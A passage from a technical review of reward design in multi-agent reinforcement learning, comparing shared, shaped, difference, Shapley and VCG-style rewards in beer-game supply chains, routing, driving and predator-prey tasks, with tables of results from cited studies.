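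Paine's *Simpler is (Sometimes) Better* (2025) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Paine compared several kinds of cost-reducing player, including a DQN, in a simulated supply chain where the other firms order as people tend to. Under plausible conditions, a player that focused on its own part of the chain still benefited the whole chain. Paine also found that simple base-stock policies remain robust when a firm has few resources for learning, another reason to compare a trained network with a well-tuned base-stock player.

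The choice of partners also limits the results. Only one firm learned at a time, so the network never had to adapt to a partner that was also learning. The simulated people all used the same weights and targets, whereas real players differ and may change their approach during a game. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues have put their agent into an online beer game that more than 4,000 people have played, but the preprint's experiments used only scripted partners.

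The preprint's 95% confidence intervals are narrow, but they describe variation between test games played by one trained network. They do not show how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the network from a different random start.

### Later tests with one learner

Rozhkov and colleagues shaped the reward differently in a four-firm chain modelled on the beer game, combining costs with a measure of how much orders vary. They used recurrent proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly in small steps instead of estimating Q-values. The recurrent network carries information from one period to the next, so it does not need the SRDQN's fixed window of past observations.

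The trained agents outperformed order-up-to rules, which include base-stock policies. They used a narrower range of orders, and the bullwhip effect shrank even when only one firm in the chain used the algorithm. The agents were rewarded partly for reducing the bullwhip effect, so the chain's total cost is a better test of whether the firms gained.

Charging for order variance resembles Pigou's toll, because erratic orders impose costs on the firms upstream. A designer can calculate the charge from one firm's orders without knowing the other firms' costs. But because variance is only a proxy for the harm, the charge gives a firm a reason to order more smoothly than the best base-stock policy would, even if it then holds more stock or runs short more often. If the charge is too high, the bullwhip effect could shrink while the chain's total cost rises. The SRDQN avoids this particular error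 because its feedback uses the other firms' actual costs.

*EnterpriseBench* (2026) also uses the one-role design, to test language models. The model plays the retailer, and its three partners follow fixed equations. The game lasts 25 weeks, and demand jumps from 100 units to 400 in week 2. The benchmark uses the retailer because it is closest to customers and most exposed to uncertain demand. The SRDQN results suggest that the choice of role can strongly affect the score. When the network's partners followed a formula, replacing a base-stock retailer with the network saved the chain only 4% in the basic case but 71% under classic demand, which has a jump similar to the one in *EnterpriseBench*. Replacing the manufacturer instead saved 79% and 21%, respectively.

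## Does shaping still work when every firm in the chain is learning?

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues suggest that several of their networks could in principle play together on one team, but they trained only one at a time, with partners that followed fixed rules. If all four firms learned at once, the feedback would still give each firm a reason to lower the others' costs, but it would be harder to learn from. The partners would keep changing their behavior, and their costs would partly reflect their own random experiments.

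### Changing partners and noisy rewards

In the basic test case, the SRDQN did best as manufacturer, apparently by shipping less than the over-reacting distributor ordered. If the distributor could learn too, and kept receiving half of what it ordered, it might learn to order twice as much, as real buyers do when they expect a supplier to ration goods. The manufacturer would then have to ship a smaller share of each order, the distributor would inflate its orders again, and each firm would keep learning the right response to behavior the other had already changed.

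A replay memory makes this worse, because many of the stored games show how the chain responded to policies that the learning partners have since dropped. If the partners were fixed, an old game would be as informative about them as a new one.

Mousa, van de Berg and colleagues (2023) warn in *An Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inventory Control Systems* that independent learners may settle on poor policies because they cannot see what the others are doing. Ziegner, Choi and colleagues (2025) add in *Iterative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the agents can cycle through policies as each adapts to the others' changes, or stop at an equilibrium that is bad for the whole chain, as when all the players in a stag hunt game choose to hunt hares.

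Exploration adds noise to any reward that includes the partners' costs. If three partners each explored at the SRDQN's final rate of 10%, there would be a 73% chance that none of them ordered at random in a given period. Over 15 periods, about as long as an order can take to work through the chain, the chance of no random orders would be below 1%. Almost every cost figure a firm received from its partners would therefore include the effects of a random order.

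*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes a trade-off. Agents learn faster from their own rewards but ignore what is good for the group. A reward that sums everyone's results corrects this, but it is noisy because it includes every agent's contribution.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the costs of four firms fluctuate independently and by the same amount, and each firm bears its own cost plus w times the others'. The variance of what it bears is then 1 + 3w² times the variance of its own cost. The number of games a firm needs to measure the effect of an action grows with this variance and shrinks with the square of the effect's size in its reward. If a selfish firm needs one unit of experience to measure an effect on its own cost, the other figures are these:

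| Weight w | To measure an effect on its own cost | To measure an equal effect on the others' costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Impossible |
| 1/2 | 1.75 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

Raising the weight from 1/2 to 1 makes it harder for a firm to learn to manage its own stock and easier to learn to help its partners. Which weight is better for learning depends on how much of the chain's cost each firm can cut by managing its own stock.

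Erratic decisions also spread along a chain when no firm is learning. When Long and colleagues ran the beer game 30 times with the language model Qwen-3 4B, the total cost averaged 1,585 but reached 2,847 in the worst run. The variation in orders between runs grew from week to week, because an unusual order changes the stock and backlogs a firm faces later. Choosing each order by majority vote among 10 or 100 samples did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the model lacked a stable ordering policy and that random slips were not the main cause. Training the model further on rewards based on the whole chain's performance made its orders much more stable, so a noisy team reward can still be good enough to learn from.

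### When every firm bears the whole chain's cost

Mousa and colleagues tested several learners in a four-firm chain modelled on the beer game. Each agent received the average profit of the four firms as its reward. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which one network, the actor, chooses the orders and another, the critic, estimates future rewards. The actor learns by comparing what happened with the critic's estimate.

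In one version, each critic saw only its own firm. In another, each critic saw every firm's observations and orders during training, while the actors still used only what their own firms could see. The critics are not needed after training, so the firms could then operate separately. For comparison, Mousa and colleagues also trained a single controller that saw everything and placed all four orders, and they computed the best possible result for a planner who knew future demand. The averages over 200 test games were:

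| Method | Score | Stock in the chain | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner who knows future demand | 619 | 49 | 3 |
| Single controller | 477 | 183 | 84 |
| Separate actors, critics that see every firm | 463 | 223 | 81 |
| Independent learners | 444 | 318 | 65 |

The independent learners scored 7% less than the single controller. Both had the same objective, so the loss came from learning separately and acting on local information, not from incentives. Giving the critics information about every firm recovered more than half of the loss. The independent learners also held far more stock, which is a sensible precaution for a firm that cannot predict its partners.

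The critics helped less in a branching network, where a supplier serves more than one firm. There the independent learners scored 642, the version with better-informed critics 651 and the single controller 716. A planning method that solved a simplified model of the network without learning scored 754, although the learners had beaten it in the four-firm chain.

Every agent in these experiments received the team's average profit, so they do not show whether a different weight would have been better. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the weight in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Echelon Inventory Management*. They used heterogeneous-agent PPO, in which agents update their policies one after another, each taking account of the updates already made. In both a serial chain and a network, the learned policies cost less than a single-agent learner's policies and standard ordering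 rules. The total cost was lower when each agent minimised a combination of its own cost and the system's cost than when it minimised the system's cost alone.

Liu and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since an agent that minimises anything other than the total has an incentive to make some decisions that harm the chain. If a share λ of the target is the agent's own cost and the rest is the system's cost, its own cost has a weight of 1 and each other firm's cost a weight of 1 − λ, so an even mixture corresponds to w = 1/2. Noise could explain why a weight below 1 does better. With less noise, the agent would learn to manage its own stock more quickly, and the chain would gain more from this than it loses through the weaker incentive. If so, the advantage should shrink with longer training or better-informed critics. Willis and colleagues found a similar but weakly supported advantage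 for partial weights when they trained seven agents to pick apples.

Complete selfishness did not give the best results either. Liu and colleagues also found that sharing information during training mattered even more than coordinating the agents' actions. This fits the improvement Mousa and colleagues got from better-informed critics.

### Training the firms one at a time

Another way to deal with changing partners is to train the learners in turn, so that the others stay fixed while one learns. Ziegner and colleagues compared this with parallel training in simulated networks of 4 to 18 stock points. As in the beer-game test case, only the retailers pay for shortages, here at 19 per unit.

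In the parallel design, each retailer bore its own cost and every other agent bore the cost of the whole network. In the design with turns, each agent bore its own cost and the costs of all the stock points it supplied, directly or indirectly. All the agents started with a base-stock rule. They then trained one at a time while the others kept their policies fixed, and each agent adopted its new policy only if that policy did better than the old one. When an agent changed its policy, its direct suppliers and customers got another turn. Training stopped when no agent could find an improvement.

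Ziegner and colleagues repeated each of 13 experiments ten times and compared the average cost with that of a near-optimal base-stock rule. Positive numbers are savings:

| Network | Stock points | Experiments | Parallel learners | Learners taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one supplier each | 4 | 4 | 4% to 7% | 6% to 14% |
| Small, several suppliers | 9 | 4 | −5% to 21% | 11% to 25% |
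| Large, one supplier each | 13 | 4 | −21% to 0% | 6% to 9% |
| Large, several suppliers | 18 | 1 | −39% | 4% |

The parallel learners settled quickly after a short, chaotic start, but in large networks they often settled on policies that did worse than the base-stock rule. Parallel training does not always lead to a poor equilibrium, though. In one of the nine-point networks, the parallel learners saved 21%, while the learners that took turns saved 11%.

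Results from the smallest network, where one warehouse supplies three retailers, show that the difference in rewards was not the only cause. Rewards there were the same in both designs, because the retailers supply nobody and so bore only their own costs, while the warehouse bore the whole network's cost. Taking turns still roughly doubled the average saving in three of the four experiments. That improvement must come from the training method, the base-stock starting point or the extra information in the design with turns, where agents could also see the stock points they supplied.

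The rewards also differ in the larger networks, and the experiments do not separate their effect from that of the other differences. Leaving out the costs of firms further up the chain removes noise from the reward and may lose little, since the SRDQN mostly helped the firms below it. But a firm with this reward has no reason to avoid the erratic orders that cause the bullwhip effect, because its suppliers bear most of that cost.

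Taking turns also requires much more training, and independent companies would find it hard to arrange because all the others must stop adapting while one firm learns. A single controller for the whole network is not always a good substitute. It did best among the learners in Mousa and colleagues' four-firm chain, but in the 18-point network it cost 62% more than the base-stock rule because it had to search through too many combinations of orders.

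### Charging a firm for its partner's shortages

All these designs assume that firms are willing to reveal their costs or profits to one another. In *Collaborating in a competitive world*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2025) consider this unrealistic for most companies and try a simpler design that penalizes each firm when its partner runs out of stock.

In the simulation, a factory supplies a retailer with no delivery delay. Customers want about 10 units per day in the high-demand version and about 2 in the low-demand version. Each unit in stock costs either firm 0.2 per day, and stock above a firm's capacity costs 1 per unit. The retailer pays 140 for each unit it is short, and the factory pays 70. The shaping term charges each firm for its partner's shortages at the partner's full rate, so the factory also pays 140 for each unit the retailer is short.

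With separate learners, the combined score fell with shaping in every case. With soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages some randomness so that the agent keeps exploring, it fell from 1,891 to 1,821 under high demand and from 224 to 156 under low demand. With PPO, it fell from 1,754 to 1,599 and from 208 to 190. However, the shaped scores include the added penalties, so every shortage counts twice, and a lower score doesn't mean that the firms earned less. Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with the printed model. At the maximum price of 6, customers who want 10 units per day would spend only 1,800 over 30 days, less than the unshaped SAC learners' score of 1,891.

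The penalty changed the agents' behaviour only slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because high demand leaves the firms little choice but to keep a lot of stock, and low demand makes shortages easy to avoid. The penalty may work best at a "Goldilocks demand" in between, but they think tuning it that closely is unrealistic when real demand keeps changing.

### When the factory can tell the truth or lie

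A year later, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, tested whether the penalty had failed because the firms knew too little about each other. They kept the two-firm chain but fixed both firms' selling prices at 6, so the retailer sold at the price it paid and could hardly make a profit. Each firm trained its own policy with SAC. The penalties were much smaller this time. The factory was penalised 20 for each unit the retailer was short, and the retailer 10 for each unit the factory was short. Each penalty was a seventh of what the partner itself paid for the shortage, so the partner's shortage costs had a weight of w = 1/7 and its other costs a weight of zero.

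The factory could also send the retailer a message about its stock. In one version it sent nothing, in another the true figure, and in a third a random number between zero and its capacity. In a mixed version, it chose between these options as it went along. The agents trained for 60,000 simulated days in games of up to 30 days, and each experiment ran ten times. For the shaped agents, the researchers added the penalties back, so the joint scores are comparable:

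| Factory's message | Low demand, unshaped | Low demand, shaped | High demand, unshaped | High demand, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −52 | 8 | 1,323 | 1,262 |
| True stock | −119 | 22 | 1,317 | 1,195 |
| Random number | −145 | −145 | 1,335 | 1,312 |
| Factory's choice | −128 | −55 | 1,311 | 1,288 |

Under low demand, shaping raised the joint score unless the messages were random. Without messages, the retailer's score rose from −95 to 3, while the factory's fell from 43 to 5. With truthful messages, both scores rose, the factory's from 72 to 110 and the retailer's from −191 to −88.

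Truthful messages were harmful without shaping. The retailer used them to cut its average stock from 9 units to 5.5, and ran short more often. Truthful messages and shaping together gave the best joint result, but shaping also worked without any messages, so a lack of information cannot fully explain the disappointing results in 2025. Wang and colleagues had also reduced the penalties, fixed the prices and corrected the scores for double counting.

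The penalty for shortages led the firms to hold less stock. The factory runs short when the retailer orders more than the factory has, so the retailer can avoid the charge by ordering less. Smaller orders lower the retailer's stock and let the factory keep less in reserve. Averaged over the four kinds of message, the retailer's stock fell from 7.3 to 4.7 units and the factory's from 20.6 to 16. At a holding cost of 0.2 per unit per day, this saves about 43 over a 30-day game, compared with an average improvement of about 69 in the joint score. Shortages became rarer at the factory and stayed about as frequent at the retailer.

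Under high demand, shaping lowered the joint score with every kind of message. Wang and colleagues point out that the factory never ran short in this version, so by the end of training the retailer's penalty was always zero. The factory may not have learned anything useful from its penalty either. In the model as printed, the retailer receives its full order even when the factory is short, so the factory can affect the retailer's shortages only through its messages. If the simulation follows these equations, a factory that sends no messages is penalized for shortages it cannot influence, and the shaping term only adds noise. The drop from 1,323 to 1,262 is also less than 5%, and the tables don't show how much the ten runs varied.

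With shaping under low demand, a factory that could choose its message scored 34, while one that always told the truth scored 110. The first factory should have been able to match the second by always telling the truth, but it did so only 31% of the time, lied 25% of the time and otherwise sent nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents had trouble finding the best strategy. Trust may be part of the reason. The retailer sees only a number and cannot tell whether it is true, so it has little reason to rely on the message unless the factory cannot lie.

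### One visible harm is only part of the cost

A penalty for the partner's shortages has some practical advantages. It is less noisy than the partner's total cost, and the firms don't have to open their books. But it gives them a different objective. Let Sᵢ be firm i's shortage cost and Kᵢ all its other costs. Sharing total cost and penalising shortages give firm i these two costs to minimise:

$$K_i + S_i + w\,(K_j + S_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad K_i + S_i + w\,S_j$$

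The first equals the pair's total cost when w = 1. The second doesn't equal the total for any value of w, because it leaves out the partner's other costs.

Suppose the retailer can save 5 over 30 days by ordering in larger batches, but the factory has to keep ten more units in stock to fill them. At 0.2 per unit per day, the extra stock costs the factory 60. The factory never runs short, so the retailer pays no penalty, however high it is set, and chooses the larger batches. This leaves the pair 55 worse off. With w = 1 in the first formula, the retailer would bear the 60 as well and keep its orders small.

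A large w causes a different problem, which is that firms can end up holding too much stock. The two firms' shaped costs add up to the true total plus w(S₁ + S₂), so the pair treats shortages as 1 + w times as expensive as they really are but counts the cost of stock only once. In the 2025 version, where w = 1, the charges for one missing unit at the retailer added up to 280 instead of 140. A higher penalty makes the overstocking worse.

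The penalty also leaves the firms with opposing interests over price. The retailer's payment to the factory is a cost to one and income to the other, so it cancels out if each firm gives the other's profit full weight. A firm that takes into account its partner's shortages but not its partner's profit still wants the best price for itself. In the 2025 experiments, where the firms could set prices, the penalty hardly changed what the separate SAC learners charged. The factory's average price rose from 5.54 to 5.66 under high demand and from 3.08 to 3.15 under low demand.

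### Cooperation without shared rewards

*Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (Bakker, Everett and colleagues, 2021) leaves the agents' rewards selfish and changes the supply chain instead. It treats the supply chain as a collective-action problem, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each prefers to leave the work to others.

Four agents move around a grid, and each owns one of the processing centres that goods must pass through in order. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each item it processes at its own centre. After each item, the centre has a 25% chance of breaking down, and repairing it takes two agents. An agent that helps with a repair loses time it could have spent processing its own items. If no agent helps, all the centres eventually break and no agent earns any more reward.

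The selfish agents learned to help each other. In a typical run, they spent the first 20 million steps learning to move around and process items. The second agent then discovered that repairing the first agent's centre brought it more items. By about 120 million steps, the first agent had learned to repair the second's centre in return, because the second only helped when its own centre was working. Many goods reached the end of the chain only after the third and fourth agents later developed the same arrangement.

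To check that the help was conditional, Bakker and colleagues replaced the third agent with one that had never learned to help, having trained where centres repaired themselves. The fourth agent then stopped repairing the third agent's centre. Each agent's own reward was enough to sustain cooperation because neighbours depended on each other and met repeatedly, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

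Changes that looked helpful could undermine this. When centres could also repair themselves, the agents helped each other less evenly and the group's total reward did not rise significantly. Agents that always worked at the same centre never learned to help. They could earn something by staying there, and leaving to help was rarely worthwhile unless another agent was already likely to return the help. Agents that trained in all four positions discovered the benefits of helping. Greater distances between centres lowered the total reward but made the help more reciprocal.

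Bakker and colleagues do not expect these findings to hold in general, and the task involves no stock levels or ordering decisions. But it shows why a designer should check which total the agents share. In a network that split into two branches after the second agent, the agents earned 269 in total, and 8.5% of the items reached the end. In one that split after the first agent, they earned only 234, but 26.1% of the items reached the end. An agent earns as much for an item lost further down the chain as for one that is delivered, so adding up everyone's rewards would not give the agents the objective of a designer who wants finished goods.

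## Can each agent be rewarded for its own contribution?

Even when the shared reward is correct, each agent has trouble telling how much of it comes from its own actions. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If twenty agents share a reward and it rises by 3, any of them could have caused the rise. An agent tends to repeat whatever it was doing when the reward was high, even if it was idle.

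Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, describe how idle agents receive more than they contributed and so have little reason to improve, while hard-working agents get low rewards for good actions when idle team-mates lower the team's result. The problem gets worse as the team grows. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare it to paying employees in stock options, which works better in a small company than in a large one, where an employee can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

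### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to subtract what the team would have achieved anyway. Let u(a) be the team's result when the agents take the joint action a. The designer picks a default action c for agent i and pays it the difference reward:

$$D_i(a) = u(a_i, a_{-i}) - u(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, which are the same in both terms. Wolpert and Tumer call this the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

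The subtraction does not change what the agents want. Suppose agent i considers switching to another action while the others carry on as before, which would turn the joint action a into a′. The subtracted term contains only the default and the others' actions, so it cancels:

$$D_i(a) - D_i(a') = \bigl[u(a) - u(c_i, a_{-i})\bigr] - \bigl[u(a') - u(c_i, a_{-i})\bigr] = u(a) - u(a')$$

A switch therefore changes the agent's reward by as much as it changes the team's result. An agent gains by switching under the difference reward exactly when it would gain under the team reward, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria. Garrido-Merchán gives this proof and notes that it works for any default. The shared equilibria include bad ones, such as both agents chasing hares in the stag hunt.

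The difference reward gives each agent a clearer signal. If the team's result is the sum of twenty independent contributions with equal variance, the difference reward removes the other nineteen from each agent's reward and cuts its variance to a twentieth. When the agents' actions interact, some noise remains, and the choice of default affects how much.

Suppose a team's penalty is the square of the gap between its total deliveries and a target, and each agent can make 0, 1 or 2 deliveries. With a default of 0 deliveries, one extra delivery by the other agents changes this agent's difference reward by 0, 2 or 4 if it makes 0, 1 or 2 deliveries, respectively. With a default of 1, the changes are 2, 0 and 2. A default close to what the agent usually does cancels more of the others' influence.

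Under some approximations, the best term to subtract is the team's result averaged over the agent's possible actions. Wolpert and Tumer call the resulting reward the Aristocrat Utility. This reward is awkward to use because the average depends on how often the agent takes each action, which changes when the reward changes. They suggest approximating it with a default near the agent's average action, even one the agent could not take, such as a third of each of three actions. In practice, this almost always gave much better team results than a default that removed the agent. COMA, an algorithm Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses a similar average over an agent's possible actions when it updates a policy.

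The choice of baseline matters a lot in large teams. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave each agent one inaccurate measuring device and let it decide whether to include the device in a set. The team tried to bring the set's average error close to zero. With 100 agents and only 200 steps, learners given the team reward struggled, those given the Aristocrat Utility did best, and a simple search that kept every improvement fell in between. With 1,000 agents, the Aristocrat learners beat the search by a factor of up to twenty. Only they used the extra devices effectively, even though agents with a fixed default had equally well-aligned incentives.

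### Holding the others fixed or letting them re-plan

Garrido-Merchán lists the difference reward as the reinforcement-learning counterpart of the VCG mechanism. After paying the VCG charge, an agent is left with the group's total value minus the most the others could have achieved without it. This has the same form as a difference reward, except that in VCG the others may reorganise in the agent's absence.

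An agent's measured contribution can be quite different depending on whether the other agents can re-plan without it. Suppose courier A handles a delivery worth 10 and courier B handles one worth 6, so the team earns 16. If A is removed and B carries on as before, the team loses 10. If B can re-plan, it takes over the more valuable delivery and the team loses only 6.

| Courier | Difference reward, with absence as the default | Utility under VCG |
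|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 |

The difference reward measures what A is doing for the team now, while VCG also accounts for how easily B could replace A. Neither subtracted term depends on A's own choice, so both rewards preserve A's incentive to help the team.

Re-planning takes much more work. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026), which applies VCG to supply-chain planning, calculates an agent's payment by solving the planning problem again without that agent. Re-planning is harder still during training, because the agents have not yet learned the best plan even for the full team.

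### Dividing the team's result exactly

In Garrido-Merchán's example, agents 1 and 2 each produce 4 when working alone, and agent 3 produces 1. Any two agents working together produce a bonus of 3, and all three together produce a bonus of 5, so the full team makes 14. If only agent 1 or only agent 2 were missing, the team would make 8, and if only agent 3 were missing, it would make 11. The difference rewards are therefore 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15.

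The extra unit comes from counting part of the bonus more than once. The bonus falls from 5 to 3 if any one agent leaves, so each of the three agents gets credit for 2 units, for a total of 6 units of credit from a bonus of 5.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by imagining that the agents join the team one at a time. Each agent receives credit for what it adds on joining, averaged over every possible order:

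| Order of joining | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Average | 5.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 |

Every row adds up to 14, so the averages do too. If v(C) is what a group C produces and N is the full team of n agents, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

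The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C join before agent i. The difference reward uses only the case where agent i joins last.

Difference rewards can also add up to less than the team's reward. If two agents could each finish a job on their own, and the job is worth 10, removing one agent leaves the team's reward unchanged, so both difference rewards are 0. The Shapley value gives each agent 5.

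*Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024) extends the Shapley value to sequential decisions and bases several learning algorithms on it. Wang argues that the extended value divides credit fairly: the credits add up to the team's result, equal contributors get equal credit, an agent that contributes nothing gets no credit, and credit reflects contribution.

A fair division can still give an agent the wrong incentive. Suppose an agent can choose between a routine job and a joint job. The routine job is worth 4 if the agent works alone and 10 if its partner helps. The joint job is worth 0 without help and 12 with it, and the partner alone produces nothing. The agent's Shapley credit is (4 + 10)/2 = 7 for the routine job and (0 + 12)/2 = 6 for the joint one, so it prefers the routine job, even though the team would get 12 from the joint job and only 10 from the routine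 one. The agent's difference reward, measured against the agent being absent, is 10 for the routine job and 12 for the joint one, so it favors the joint job.

So the Shapley value is better suited to dividing real money, where the shares have to add up. A trainer can usually tolerate an overcount of 1, but Garrido-Merchán notes that exact sums matter when the credits are learning targets for a system that adds the agents' values together.

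### The cost of asking what would have happened

To reward every agent once, the designer has to evaluate this many cases:

| Method | Cases for 4 agents | Cases for 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1 | 1 |
| Difference reward | 5 | 21 |
| VCG | 5, each with a new plan | 21, each with a new plan |
| Shapley value | 16 | about 1 million |

Methods based on the Shapley value usually average over a random sample of joining orders. *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (2026), which divides the cost of imbalances among pooled electricity consumers, finds that VCG needs n + 1 evaluations for n consumers. It also shows that VCG never collects money from any consumer in that setting, so the organiser runs a deficit. The deficit rules out VCG for billing but would not matter in training.

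Delays increase the computation further. In the beer game, an order doesn't affect costs in the period when the firm places it, so comparing that period's costs with and without the order would always show a difference of zero. A designer would have to replay the rest of the game with a default order and the same customer demand. For a 100-period game, judging each of one firm's orders this way takes 5,050 simulated periods. The partners would react to the changed shipments, so the designer would keep their ordering rules fixed but let their orders change.

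The designer must also use each comparison only to judge the order it was made for. If the designer added the comparisons up into one reward for the whole game, a firm could gain by getting into situations where the default order would be disastrous, because the baseline for a later order depends on the stock that earlier orders left behind.

A single replay in which the firm follows a base-stock policy throughout would take less computation. Subtracting the replay's cost would remove much of the effect of random customer demand from the SRDQN's feedback, but it would not show which orders helped.

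### A penalty modelled on VCG

Matsunami, Okuhara and Ito (2021), in *Reward Design for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Penalty*, subtract a charge modelled on the VCG payment from each agent's own reward. Matsunami's doctoral thesis, *A Study on Teaming Mechanisms in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the method in detail. Agent i receives

$$r_i = \alpha R_i - p_i, \qquad p_i = V_{-i}(\text{without } i) - V_{-i}(\text{with } i)$$

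R is a reward for the agent's own behaviour, V₋ᵢ is the value of the situation to the other agents, and α sets the balance between the two. The program leaves agent i out of the formula and keeps every other agent's speed or position the same, whereas in VCG the other agents would re-plan.

The penalty is therefore closely related to the difference reward. If vᵢ is agent i's own share of the team's value, the difference reward for that value is vᵢ − pᵢ. Matsunami's difference-reward baseline adds αRᵢ to this, so it differs from the penalty method only by including vᵢ.

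In the driving task, 5, 10 or 15 cars start at speeds between 0 and 4. At each of 30 steps, a car can speed up by 1, slow down by 1 or hold its speed, up to a maximum of 10. Its own reward is higher the closer it is to top speed. The team's value falls with the gap between each car's speed and that of the car that differs from it most. Matsunami set α to 0.2, because matching speeds matters more for safety than going fast. Each car trained its own DQN for 10,000 games, and each experiment ran ten times. The table shows the average team score, where 0 would be perfect:

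| Reward | 5 cars | 10 cars | 15 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −3.44 | −4.61 | −3.44 |
| Difference reward | −4.95 | −7.21 | −8.18 |
| Team reward | −8.48 | −11.75 | −15.44 |

The penalty outperformed both baselines at every team size, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Matsunami attributes this to the fact that it doesn't penalize a car for other cars' mistakes. For example, if four of five cars are at top speed and the fifth is slightly slower, a car at top speed gets −0.2 under the difference reward and 0 under the penalty.

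The difficulty of getting the cars to speed up together probably also plays a part. Suppose five cars are travelling at 5 and one accelerates to 6. It gains 0.02 for its own speed but immediately loses 1 under the difference reward or 0.8 with the penalty. Travelling slowly together is therefore a trap, like chasing hares in the stag hunt, and leaving out vᵢ makes the trap slightly weaker.

The cars' behaviour fits this explanation. The cars all slowed to a stop in the most typical five-car run with the team reward and the most typical ten-car run with the difference reward. With the penalty, they sped up together, and the faster ones held back while the slower ones caught up. When Matsunami raised α to 1, which rewards speed more strongly, the difference reward did nearly as well as the penalty. Its typical 15-car run scored −8.34, compared with −7.49 for the penalty.

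In the predator-prey task, three to five predators chase a single prey around a grid. The prey follows a script and moves as fast as they do, so they have to work together to trap it. Matsunami tested each trained team on 1,000 games and measured how often it caught the prey:

| Reward | 3 predators, 7 × 7 grid | 4 predators, 9 × 9 grid | 5 predators, 11 × 11 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 97% | 77% | 32% |
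| Difference reward | 96% | 44% | 31% |
| Team reward | 65% | 27% | 24% |

The penalty significantly beat the team reward on all three grids, but the difference reward only on the middle one. The p-values against the difference reward on the other two grids were 0.48 and 0.53. The thesis mistakenly marks the 0.48 as significant.

The reward formulas may explain why the difference reward did badly on the middle grid. Suppose three predators are 2, 4 and 6 cells from the prey. Before scaling, the penalty method gives the nearest predator a penalty of 2, which shrinks as it moves closer. The difference-reward baseline gives it a penalty of 6, the distance of the farthest predator. That penalty stays the same as the nearest predator approaches, until it catches the prey, because the value function rewards the predators for staying equally far from the prey and the resulting vᵢ cancels the reward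 for approaching.

The experiments therefore show only that the penalty worked better than difference rewards with these particular value functions. Matsunami acknowledges that a designer could build the difference reward in other ways. The comparison with the team reward in the chase is also uneven, because only the other two methods include a hint about closing in together.

### Training a world without the agent

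A formula can't leave out an agent when the team's work depends on every member. Matsunami's later method handles this case by training an extra team for each agent, without that agent. The penalty compares the Q-values that the other agents learn in this smaller team with those they learn in the full team. This is closer to VCG because the others can adapt to the agent's absence.

It also takes a lot of computation, because a team of n agents needs n² learners, which is 16 for four agents and 10,000 for a hundred. Each agent's reward now depends on the others' Q-values, which they learn from rewards that depend on its own Q-values. Matsunami leaves open whether this process reliably leads to cooperation.

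In one test, four agents on a ten-by-ten grid had to spread out to observe four points, and only the best view of each point counted. The new method came second to a difference reward combined with a potential that encouraged the agents to leave the centre, where they started. That potential relied on the designer knowing that the points were far from the centre. Agents given the team reward had trouble learning to approach the points at all, and did worse than agents rewarded only for their own observations.

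Selfish rewards failed in the other test, where 100 agents chose between five sections of a beach. A section with x agents has a value of x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at 7 agents. The best arrangement puts 7 agents in each of four sections and the other 72 in the fifth, for a total value of about 10.3. An even split has a total value of about 5.7.

If each visitor's reward is the value of its section, a visitor in the crowd can raise its own reward from almost 0 to 2.55 by moving to a good section, even though this lowers the total. The difference reward discourages the move, giving about −0.024 for moving and −0.0003 for staying. In the experiment, selfish learners made the total worse as training went on, while the difference reward worked very well. Matsunami's method was the next best among methods without built-in knowledge, and a higher learning rate brought its performance close to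 that of the difference reward.

The new method started from the agents' own rewards in the grid task and from the team reward in the beach task. A designer would have to know which of these rewards suits a new task.

### Mixing team and local rewards

Mao and colleagues tried a simpler approach on computer networks, where routers decide how to split traffic between several paths. The goal was to minimize the load on the busiest link. The team reward was 1 minus the share of that link's capacity in use. A local reward applied the same formula to only some of the links, either those attached to the router or all those its traffic could reach.

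They also tested the sum of the team reward and a local reward, and a version in which the weight on the local reward gradually fell during training. They ran each setting ten times and recorded how often training converged:

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Local, attached links | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Local, reachable links | 50% | 50% | 20% |
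| Team + attached links | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Team + reachable links | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Team + attached links, fading | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Team + reachable links, fading | 90% | 90% | 50% |

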